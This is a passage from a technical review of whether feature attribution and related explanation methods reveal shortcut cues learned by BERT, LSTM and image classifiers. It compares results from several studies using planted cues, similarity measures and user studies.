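| LSTM, LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

The first row is the best evidence for the view. For BERT, the gradient norm scored at least 0.99 in seven of nine settings. The two lower scores, 0.96 and 0.87, come from IMDB, which has the longest texts. Even there, the mean rank needed to cover both cue tokens rounded to 2, the best possible value, so a cue token outside the top two was usually just below them. Using the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) instead of the L2 norm made no difference.

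The same method did much worse on the LSTM. On two-token cues its precision was about one half, and its mean rank was between 11 and 50. Gradient times input found every single-token cue on the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context cue in IMDB. Its mean rank there was 212, worse than the 161 of a random ranking. Bastings and colleagues conclude that success on single-token cues is not enough to recommend a method for finding shortcuts in general.

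The LSTM results also weaken this view. On two-token cues, no method was best across the three datasets. Gradient times input scored highest on the ordered pair in SST2, integrated gradients with a zero baseline on the ordered pair in Toxicity, and LIME with deleted tokens on the token in context in both IMDB and Toxicity. Even the best setting did not reliably find the token in context in IMDB, where it scored 0.73 with a mean rank of 76.

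### Why the gradient norm works when the average fails

BERT's gradient for a token is a list of 768 numbers, which the user has to reduce to one score. Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel, so a token can score low even when the output is very sensitive to it. Suppose the list had only two entries, and a cue token had the gradient $(3, -4)$ and an ordinary word $(0.5, 0.7)$. The L2 norm ranks the cue token first, with 5 against about 0.86, but the average ranks the ordinary word first, with $0.6$ against $-0.5$.

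Bastings and colleagues cite this setting to explain an earlier failure. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the gradient, reported in 2021 that attribution methods ranked a planted token first only 12 to 13 percent of the time on SST2. But averaging can explain only part of that result, because when Bastings and colleagues tried it on the same dataset, the token still ranked first 41 percent of the time.

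It is less clear why the norm works for BERT and not for the LSTM. They suggest that BERT's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the gradient less noisy. This is a hypothesis, since they did not compare otherwise identical models with and without residual connections.

### Why gradient times input fails for BERT

Gradient times input seems to fail on BERT largely because it gets the sign wrong. In SST2 it ranked the single cue token first in 29 percent of texts, but the token's average rank was 17, so it must have ranked about 23rd or 24th on average in the other texts. SST2 texts average only about 20 tokens (slightly more once BERT splits rare words into pieces), so the token was probably near the bottom in most failures. If so, the method gave it a large negative score, which marks it as evidence against the prediction. A developer who looked at the strongest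 scores of either sign could still notice the token but would misunderstand its role.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give a mathematical reason to distrust this method for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. They start from the requirement that the scores of all inputs add up to the output, and check layer by layer whether gradient times input preserves the total. One kind of layer, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean from a set of numbers $x_i$ and divides by their spread:

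$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Writing $R$ for the gradient-times-input score, they prove that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, only about a thousandth of the total remains. This is because gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking the input to zero, but LayerNorm scales a shrunken input back up, so the output barely changes. Attention layers also change the total, because the proportions in which they mix tokens depend on the tokens.

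This property would also explain an odd result in the planted-cue tests. For BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient times input, to two decimals, in all nine settings. Every point on the line from zeros to the text is a shrunken copy $t\mathbf{x}$ of the embeddings. If these enter a LayerNorm directly, the network's output is nearly the same at every point, and

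$$f(t\mathbf{x}) \approx f(\mathbf{x}) \quad\text{implies}\quad \nabla f(t\mathbf{x}) \approx \tfrac{1}{t}\, \nabla f(\mathbf{x})$$

The gradients along the path then differ only by a factor that is the same for all tokens, so averaging them cannot change the ranking. Bastings and colleagues report the match but do not explain it. The two methods do differ on their LSTM, which has no LayerNorm. On the token in context in IMDB, gradient times input scores 0.35 and integrated gradients scores 0.67.

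Ali and colleagues propose repairing the method by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants while computing the gradient. When they added or removed tokens in order of attribution score, the repaired method beat the existing methods on most of their tasks. Bastings and colleagues did not test it, so its precision on these cues is unknown. The criticism does not apply to the gradient norm, because nobody expects the norms to add up to the output.

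### Saturation, baselines and missing words

A classifier first computes a raw output $f$, called a logit, and then converts it into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Users can explain either number. The gradients are related by

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\, \nabla f$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $f = 0$ and about 0.0025 when $f = 6$, where the model is 99.8 percent confident. This effect, called saturation, shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so a ranking by gradient norm stays the same. Consistent with this, Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between logits and probabilities hardly mattered for the simpler gradient methods.

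The choice between logits and probabilities matters for integrated gradients, which add up gradients from many points between the baseline and the text. With probabilities, a point where the prediction is uncertain can count a hundred times as much as one where it is confident. For BERT with the mask token as baseline, switching from logits to probabilities lowered precision on single tokens in Toxicity from 0.69 to 0.27. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely helped. It helped most clearly with probabilities on the token-in-context cue, perhaps because 100 steps put too few points in the short stretch where the prediction changes.

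The baseline had an even larger effect. For the ordered-pair cue in SST2, precision on BERT was 0.31 with zeros, 0.71 with the mask token, and 0.14 with the padding token. The mask token was usually the best baseline for BERT, but integrated gradients still scored far below the gradient norm in most settings when using it. For the LSTM, the baseline made little difference on single-token cues, but for the token-in-context cue in Toxicity, precision was 0.95 with zeros and 0.71 with the unknown-word token.

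Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that this dependence is not a defect in itself, because each baseline answers a different question. They object when researchers do not state their baseline or present one result as the only correct one. That is reasonable, but a developer looking for shortcuts in a classifier has a specific question, and planting a cue is a way to find out which baseline answers it.

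LIME has a similar problem, because the user must decide what replaces a missing word. With BERT and 3,000 altered copies of each text, average precision over the nine settings was 0.83 for the unknown-word token, 0.78 for the mask token and 0.76 for deletion. The largest gap was on SST2 with the token in context, where the unknown-word token scored 0.88 and the mask token 0.62.

Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that this depends on what BERT has learned about each token. The mask token appears in pretraining, when BERT learns to predict hidden words, but not in training for classification. In their setup, the unknown-word token does appear in classification training, partly because they randomly replace some words with it. The classifier's output on a masked text might therefore reflect how unusual the input is. They did not try the unknown-word token as a baseline for BERT's integrated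 gradients, which would have been a useful check.

The number of copies matters because LIME fits one weight per token. An IMDB review has roughly 200 tokens, so 100 copies cannot determine all the weights. With the unknown-word token, LIME's average precision for BERT rose from 0.68 with 100 copies to 0.82 with 1,000. Tripling the number to 3,000 added only about 0.01.

Later researchers have also used settings that these tests did not cover. *DBR* (2025), which presents a method for making classifiers rely less on shortcuts, identifies suspect tokens by the L2 norm of their integrated gradients. Bastings and colleagues tested only the usual version, which sums the signed components. Taking the norm may keep positive and negative components from cancelling, but their scores for integrated gradients are not evidence for or against the norm version.

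### How far these results extend

Every score comes from one trained model and one run. This is a minor weakness for the gradient norm on BERT, because nine separately trained models gave nearly the same result. It matters more for small differences, such as LIME's scores of 0.77 and 0.78 on one cue with different replacements. LIME chooses its copies at random, so a second run could easily reverse the order of those two scores.

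The tasks were all in English and had two classes. The BERT model had 109 million parameters and the LSTM about 5 million, which was small even in 2022, and Bastings and colleagues warn that models of other sizes may behave differently. There is some evidence that the best method still depends on the model. *NormXLogit* (2024) compares methods on BERT, DeBERTa and Llama 2 by removing the tokens they rank highest. On MultiNLI, the method it introduces beat the gradient-based ones for Llama 2 and BERT, while integrated gradients did slightly better for DeBERTa. Removing tokens is an indirect measure, with the weaknesses already described, so these results don't show which method would find a planted cue in Llama 2.

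The cues were also unusually strong. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which attributes shortcuts to attention heads in GPT-2, points out that this line of work uses an extreme case, an invented token that always determines the label. A real cue usually makes a label more or less likely without determining it, and the classifier weighs it against other evidence. A method that ranks the invented token first may not rank a weaker cue first.

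### Attention and rationales on beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues found faults in every kind of explanation they tested on their altered datasets. They write that their results "cast doubt" on using such methods to detect spurious correlations, which is the use that Bastings and colleagues recommend.

Their text experiments used the 12,000 beer reviews described earlier, in which only the articles predicted the label. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, with an attention layer. After the first model's attention barely favored the articles, they made the test harder by splitting each review in half and letting the articles in only one half predict the label. In the other half, they changed all articles to a single one chosen at random. A correct explanation should mark the predictive articles but not the others.

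They trained 11 models for each version, and all exceeded 97 percent accuracy. The table gives the share of attention that each group of words received, with the standard deviation across models, and the group's share of all words in brackets. Percentages are rounded.

| Which articles predict the label | Predictive articles | Other articles | Remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% ± 2 (8%) | none | 90% ± 2 (92%) |
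| First half only | 16% ± 26 (4%) | 6% ± 4 (4%) | 78% ± 25 (92%) |
| Second half only | 12% ± 8 (4%) | 13% ± 9 (4%) | 75% ± 17 (92%) |

In all three versions, at least three quarters of the attention went to words that could not help with the prediction. When only the second half mattered, the useless articles got slightly more attention than the useful ones. A plausible reason is that the attention layer mixes vectors the LSTM has computed for each position after reading the surrounding text, not the words themselves. The vector for "hops" can therefore carry information about a nearby "the", and the classifier can use the article without attending to its position.

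The first model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the version in the second row, where the standard deviation is large, put its attention exclusively on the predictive articles. From that model alone, they could have reported that attention identifies the cue perfectly, but the pattern disappeared when they trained ten more models on the same kind of data. This is a good reason to be cautious about any result from a single training run, including the LSTM scores of Bastings and colleagues.

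Rationale models did better. In these models, a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those, so the explanation always contains every word the classifier received. Zhou and colleagues trained the selector in two ways, one using reinforcement learning and the other making the selection continuous so that ordinary gradient training works. The selectors picked between 7 and 15 percent of the words. When all articles predicted the label, both versions selected almost exactly the right words, except for one continuous model at the lowest percentage. That model tended to pick the first few words of each review but still included some articles.

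When only half the articles mattered, the selected words were still almost all articles, but often the wrong ones. The reinforcement-learning version in particular missed some predictive articles and selected useless ones. Zhou and colleagues consider this worse than selecting an unrelated word, because it suggests that the classifier relies on articles it actually ignores. Still, a developer who saw a rationale made up almost entirely of "a" and "the" would have found the problem with the data. The mistake would matter more to someone trying to work out the classifier's exact rule.

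### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' experiments hardly overlap. Zhou and colleagues tested gradients, LIME and SHAP only on images, and on text they tested only attention and rationales. Bastings and colleagues tested gradients and LIME on text but left out attention, citing earlier evidence against it. The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because an LSTM's attention can be a poor guide even if BERT's gradient norm is a good one.

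They also set different standards. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of the total score that falls on the cue features $F$,

$$\mathrm{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

and they want it to be close to 1 when the model uses nothing else. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the cue token scores 10, and every other token scores 1. The method ranks the cue first, so its precision is 1, but the cue's share of the total is only $10/109$, or about 9 percent. By the first measure the method is perfect and by the second it has failed. For a developer who wants to know where to look, precision is the better measure. A low share matters more if the developer wants to know whether the model uses anything besides the cue. The difference in measures does not rescue attention, because the articles usually did not stand out from other words, or did so only next to their neighbors.

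The image experiments raise a more substantial problem. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on bird photographs with random labels and altered only the photographs labeled positive, for example by adding a watermark. None of the five methods consistently put nearly all of its score on the altered region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 percent of its score on an altered region that covered 40 percent of the image. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark that was present than at detecting that its absence had caused a negative prediction. Zhou and colleagues note that LIME can easily hide a watermark but cannot easily add one.

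The text protocol does not test whether attribution methods can reveal a cue that consists of a missing word. Every synthetic review contains cue tokens, whichever label they set, so there is always something to highlight. In real data, a classifier that has learned to associate negation with contradiction may treat a hypothesis without negation as a sign of entailment, and highlighting words in the input cannot show that "not" is missing.

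A recent experiment found a similar imbalance inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used attribution to score features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features. They compared pairs of sentences that differed by one known change in sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 at locating inserted sentiment and 0.520 at locating deleted sentiment. The parallel is only partial because these scores concern internal features instead of words, but the result makes it seem less likely that the problem is specific to photographs.

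The two groups differ in tone but give similar practical advice. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then check that their explanation method highlights it. Bastings and colleagues provide a procedure for doing this with text, and all their experiments together took only 35 hours on specialized chips. The procedure also adapts easily to other cues. *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023), for instance, uses it with sequences of four invented tokens.

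A dry run is informative only if the planted cue resembles the one the real classifier has learned, which Sarpong and Commey list as the main limitation of the approach. A developer who plants single tokens in IMDB reviews and tests an LSTM would see gradient times input score a perfect 1.00 and might reasonably choose it. If the real shortcut needed a second token as context, the method's precision could be only 0.35.

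## The view that explanations fail when the cue is unknown in advance

In tests with a planted cue, precision@k measures whether an explanation ranks that cue highly. A developer with a real classifier can't run this check, because she doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, argue that success on known cues is therefore weak evidence that explanations will help her. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for grading arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a tag printed on some hospital's images. They conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue someone already suspects, but don't reliably reveal an unsuspected one.

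They tested three families of explanation, and each needs the engineer to know something about the cue. Feature attribution can mark the tag only if she explains an image that has one and asks about the class the tag predicts. Training-data attribution can point her to tagged training images only if she starts from a tagged image, and she must then notice what those images share.

The third family, concept activation, requires the user to name the cue. In TCAV, the version tested, the user collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations on those images from its activations on others. The classifier gives a direction in activation space, and TCAV measures how strongly the output for a class responds to movement in that direction. TCAV can't produce a score for hospital tags unless someone thinks to collect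 images that show them.

### Which faults attribution revealed in 2020

This conclusion qualifies a more favorable result from some of the same researchers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created four kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked which ones feature attribution exposed. They compared attribution maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

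| Fault | How they created it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | All birds in front of sky, all dogs in front of bamboo | Emphasis on the background (similarity to a target map 0.78 to 0.98) |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10 percent of the training labels | Almost no visible change for the mislabeled images (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost weights | Reset a trained network's layers to random values, from the top down | Guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed |
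| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things | Maps often looked like those of a network trained on clothing |

Only the background showed up clearly, and the evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the scores. The target map was lenient because it weighted the background by the same method's map of an empty background. Against a plain mask of the background, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. Zhou and colleagues also disputed this dataset's ground truth. The network was 97 percent accurate on backgrounds without animals, so it had learned to use the backgrounds, but it may have used the animals too.

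In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. When shown gradient maps, they gave a median rating of 4 to a sound classifier and 2 to one that used image backgrounds. Most participants who saw the background-based classifier said the highlights were not where they expected. Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. Users can't rely on wrong predictions to detect a shortcut that still gives correct ones on the images at hand.

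### Models that verifiably use or ignore the cue

For the 2022 tests, Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays labeled by stage of bone growth, knee X-rays labeled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of a single class. For example, every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class got a tag reading "MGH".

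To verify that a model used the cue, they took images without it that the model had assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A model counted as using the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Because this check identified both kinds of model, researchers could also examine what explanations look like when a model ignores a visible cue.

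They defined four measures, each a similarity between two explanations:

| Measure | Explanations compared | Images | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue (K-SSD) | Shortcut model and ideal explanation | With cue | The method points to the cue |
| Unknown cue (CCM) | Shortcut model and clean model | Without cue | Nothing looks unusual |
| False alarm (FAM) | Clean model and shortcut model | With cue | A clean model looks as if it used the cue |
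| False alarm against ground truth (FAM-GT) | Clean model and ideal explanation of the shortcut model | With cue | The method marks a cue that the model ignores |

The second measure, called "cause for concern", simulates the engineer's situation, in which she has only images without the tag. It tests whether anything about the explanations for those images would make her suspicious.

### Scores for the tag and the blur

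For feature attribution, they again measured similarity by SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for hand X-rays, first for the tag and then for the blur. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
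|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.51 |

The methods failed most clearly on blur. Across all three tasks, no method scored above 0.35 for it on the known-cue measure, so the maps didn't identify the blur even when the images were blurred and the model relied on it. Explanations can therefore fail even when the cue is known in advance.

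The false alarms are nearly as damaging. On dog photographs, gradient maps from clean models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal "tag only" map, compared with 0.71 for maps from models that used the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model used it. The gap was wider on hand X-rays, at 0.56 against 0.65, but still small.

The scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that the maps would not alert a user to the shortcut. But apart from guided backpropagation, the tag scores lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the shortcut and clean models' maps looked rather different. Perhaps any two separately trained networks produce maps this different, in which case the difference would not reveal the shortcut. Comparing pairs of clean models would settle this, but the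 published tables don't include that comparison. Guided backpropagation scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.75, but the 2020 tests had already found that its maps barely depend on the network's upper layers, so one would expect similar maps from it whatever the model has learned.

TCAV did better on some measures. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, its scores distinguished shortcut models from clean ones, and it produced no clear false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, a statistical test showed no significant difference between the two kinds of model. They also considered a method that cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so the user doesn't have to think of any. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images they tried, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

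Training-data attribution ranked more tagged training images near the top when the model used the tag and the test image had one. But the share of top-ranked examples from the test image's class, a common quality check, also rose for models that used the tag. This is expected when all tagged training images belong to one class, and it could make a user more confident in a faulty model.

### A study with 200 participants

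Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning, clean model | No warning, shortcut model | Warning, clean model | Warning, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
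| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the shortcut model. After a warning, only the participants who saw TCAV scores rejected it, and TCAV is the method that names the cue for them. This result supports the view directly because it is based on people's decisions, not on picture similarity.

The explanations were still of some use to people without a warning. All three groups with explanations rated the shortcut model 3, compared with 4 in the group that saw only predictions, and these differences were statistically significant. The training examples lowered ratings of the clean model just as much, so they made people warier without helping them tell the models apart. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the shortcut model's rating. One point is a small difference on this scale, since participants who had a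 warning but no explanation rated the shortcut model a point higher than the clean one.

About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 of the 200 were unfamiliar with the field, so specialists might do better. In the 2020 study, where participants apparently got no warning about backgrounds either, gradient maps were associated with a two-point drop, perhaps because a highlighted background is easier to notice than a highlighted tag.

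### The reply: Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reject the measures above and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They replace the human reader with a detector, a classifier trained to predict from an explanation whether it came from a shortcut model or a clean one, and use its accuracy as the score. A score of 0.5 means the detector found nothing in the explanations that distinguishes the two models.

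The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of explanation, the lowest average loss a detector can reach, in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if shortcut and clean models produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. In practice the detectors weren't good enough for their loss to approximate this, so the researchers report accuracy. Accuracy has the same meaning for every family of explanation, whereas Adebayo's measures use a different similarity function for each.

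The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones to recognize shapes in computer-generated pictures. They trained the detector on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The table gives accuracy on two datasets, dSprites and then 3dshapes.

| Cue | Integrated gradients | Training-data attribution | Concept extraction |
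|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

All the scores are above chance. The most surprising ones come from pictures without the cue, in classes unrelated to it. On these, the detector was still at least 98 percent accurate with integrated gradients on 3dshapes, and between 59 and 69 percent on dSprites. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in such 3dshapes maps from which a person could recognize that the model had a shortcut. They conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about unknown cues, but in a form that people can't perceive.

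They also exposed a weakness in the older measures by scoring artificial explanations. A map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to a perfect map's 1.000. The detector separated the two clearly, giving noise 0.51 and perfect maps 0.82. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random pictures have an SSIM close to zero, so the groups presumably scaled their maps differently. Either way, an SSIM score means little without a baseline from the same setup.

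However, the cue was unknown only in a limited sense, because the detector had learned from 70 models with exactly the cue it then had to detect. The engineer has one model and no confirmed examples of its fault. Training the detector on squares and stripes and testing it on noise would come closer to her situation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares a similar trained model with people and reports that it does relatively well with explanations people can use and worse with those they can't. But those people had first practiced on 15 cases with feedback, which someone facing an unknown cue can't do. So the results of Cardozo and colleagues show that the information exists, which Adebayo's measures had left in doubt, but not that a developer could find it.

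The information may also not be there. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for moderately rich classes of model, methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behavior, including whether it uses a spurious feature. The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to a difference in output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. It shows that these methods can fail, which is compatible with their succeeding on the shape pictures. It doesn't cover the gradient norm, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, but this still requires someone to suspect the cue first.

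### Which parts carry over to text

All of these experiments used images, and Adebayo and colleagues refer readers to Bastings and colleagues for text. The numbers don't transfer to text because SSIM measures how alike two pictures look, and pictures can look alike even when they rank pixels very differently. In the 2020 tests, gradient maps of clothing from two differently trained networks had an SSIM of 0.7, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was practically zero. Readers of text explanations look mostly at which words come first, so maps that look alike could correspond to very different lists of top words.

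The argument about missing cues applies to text too, because it doesn't depend on the medium. If a review contains no typed score, highlighting its words can't show that the classifier uses typed scores. Few of the reviews that Idahl and colleagues used contained their decoy word, "movie".

Once the cue is in the text, the comparison with the tag favors explanations more than this view suggests. BERT's gradient norm ranks an invented token first, and a developer will find that odd even if she suspected nothing. An ordinary word is harder to recognize as a problem. If "movie" ranks first for a film review, she has to realize that such a natural word shouldn't decide the label. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difficulty with images when they varied how visible a planted change was, for example by changing the font size of a watermark. Only SHAP on watermarks improved consistently with visibility,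 and the researchers point out that developers most need help with changes that are hard to see.

The closest counterparts to the blur in text are style and topic. The blur covers the whole background and a writing style runs through a whole text, so no single place stands out. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts based on the occurrence of particular text from those based on style, such as Shakespearean wording, and on concepts, such as whether a beer review discusses aroma. Suppose a classifier treats Shakespearean reviews as positive, and 80 words in a review each add 0.05 to its output for this reason, while "awful" subtracts 1.5. The style adds 4 in total and decides the prediction, but the score for "awful" is 30 times as large in magnitude as that of any word that carries the style. A list of the top words therefore hides the reason for the prediction, even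 though every score is correct.

Researchers could draw a mask around the blurred background and compare maps with it, but for style it isn't clear which words a correct explanation should mark. Precision among the top-ranked words therefore has no obvious definition. Like style, the noise in Cardozo and colleagues' experiments was spread over the whole image, yet their detector recognized it from attribution maps with 72 to 99 percent accuracy. Scores for a text could similarly contain a pattern that reveals reliance on style, although none of these studies tested this.

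Researchers can now search for unknown word patterns without using explanations. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model read unlabeled training examples and propose patterns as small programs that return true or false for any text. They keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then use counterfactual edits to test whether the classifier uses them. In online comments, this method found patterns for six of the eight identity groups annotated in the dataset, while the ten single words most strongly associated with a label were all insults and covered none of the groups. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that topic and style can't be written as such programs, so the method can't find the cues that highlights handle worst.

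### False alarms when shortcuts are rare

False alarms matter more when nobody knows the cue, because a developer with no particular suspicion must take every odd highlight seriously. The rationale models that selected useless articles in beer reviews show that false alarms occur in text too. Precision doesn't measure them, since it applies to models that use the cue. The protocol of Bastings and colleagues already includes training a clean model, so one could insert the planted tokens into that model's input texts and check how high the explanation method ranks them.

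How much an alarm is worth also depends on how common shortcuts are. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of models use a shortcut, that an explanation method raises an alarm for 90 percent of those, and that it also raises one for 30 percent of clean models. Among 1,000 models, 100 use a shortcut and 90 of them trigger an alarm. Of the 900 clean models, 270 do. The probability that an alarm is right is

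$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = \frac{90}{360} = 25\%$$

Three alarms out of four are false, although the method catches nearly every shortcut. Raising detection to 100 percent would lift the figure only to 27 percent, whereas cutting false alarms from 30 to 10 percent would lift it to 50. The absence of an alarm is more informative here, since only 10 of the 640 models without one use a shortcut. (The false-alarm scores of Adebayo and colleagues can't be put into this formula, because a similarity of 0.56 between two maps is not a rate of 56 percent.)

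The more words someone examines, the more likely it is that a harmless one will look suspicious. If each of 20 harmless words has an independent 5 percent chance of appearing suspiciously important, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

All of this concerns accidental shortcuts, but developers can also deliberately build classifiers so that explanations hide the cue.

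A developer can easily check whether a highlighted word is a false alarm. Once a highlight makes her suspect "eastwood", she has a specific cue to test, and she can replace the name in a few hundred reviews and see whether the predictions change. An explanation that is right a quarter of the time can therefore still be useful. But she can't run this test on a cue that never appeared in the texts she explained, or on one spread so thinly over the words that none looked suspicious.

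## The view that word highlights are not enough

A highlighted name such as "eastwood" gives a developer something to test, but some cues never show up as a suspicious word. In natural language inference, many classifiers tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share most of their words. Take the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". A model that handles the passive voice correctly uses the words "manager", "secretary" and "encouraged", and so does a model that only checks for shared words. Perfectly faithful highlights could look the same for both models, so they would give a developer no reason to suspect a shortcut.

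Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, argue that highlights "will necessarily fail" on tasks that depend on how words relate to each other. They add that highlights show which words mattered but not why. A cue is spurious because of its correlation with the label across the training data, and one highlighted text contains no information about the other texts. For example, if "movie" ranks first in a review, the highlight can't show that every training review with that word was positive.

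Developers can partly overcome this problem by combining highlights from many texts. Ebert and colleagues noticed the typed film scores when they grouped 2,500 reviews by their top-ranked words. But combining highlights doesn't help with word overlap, because the shared words are different in every pair. Researchers have therefore tried other kinds of evidence: influential training examples, rules extracted from a whole dataset, and edits that remove a suspected pattern.

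### Tracing a prediction to training examples

The direct way to measure how much a training example influenced a prediction is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two predictions. Doing this for each of 10,000 training examples means retraining 10,000 times. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to use them on modern machine learning models.

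Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $L(x_i, y_i)$ its loss on training example $i$, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Slightly increasing the weight $\epsilon_i$ of example $i$ in training would move the parameters by

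$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon_i} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i)$$

Han and colleagues then calculate how this movement would change the loss on a test text. They measure that loss against the label the model predicted, $\hat{y}$, because they want to explain the prediction whether or not it is correct. The influence of example $i$ is the resulting fall in loss:

$$I_i = \nabla_\theta L_{\hat{y}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i)$$

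The score is high when training on the example moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the model more confident in its prediction. Removing the example should lower the model's confidence if the score is positive and raise it if the score is negative.

The theory guarantees an accurate estimate only if the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and training has reached that point. Neither is true of BERT. Han and colleagues added a constant to $H$ so that they could invert it, and checked the scores by retraining. They removed a tenth of the 10,000 training examples at a time and measured the average change in the model's confidence, repeating this with five random seeds:

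| Removed examples | Sentiment (SST2) | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.0% ± 1.1 | −11.6% ± 2.1 |
| Most opposing | +0.2% ± 0.5 | +2.0% ± 1.4 |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.3% ± 0.5 | +1.0% ± 1.0 |
| Random | −1.7% ± 0.5 | +0.1% ± 1.1 |

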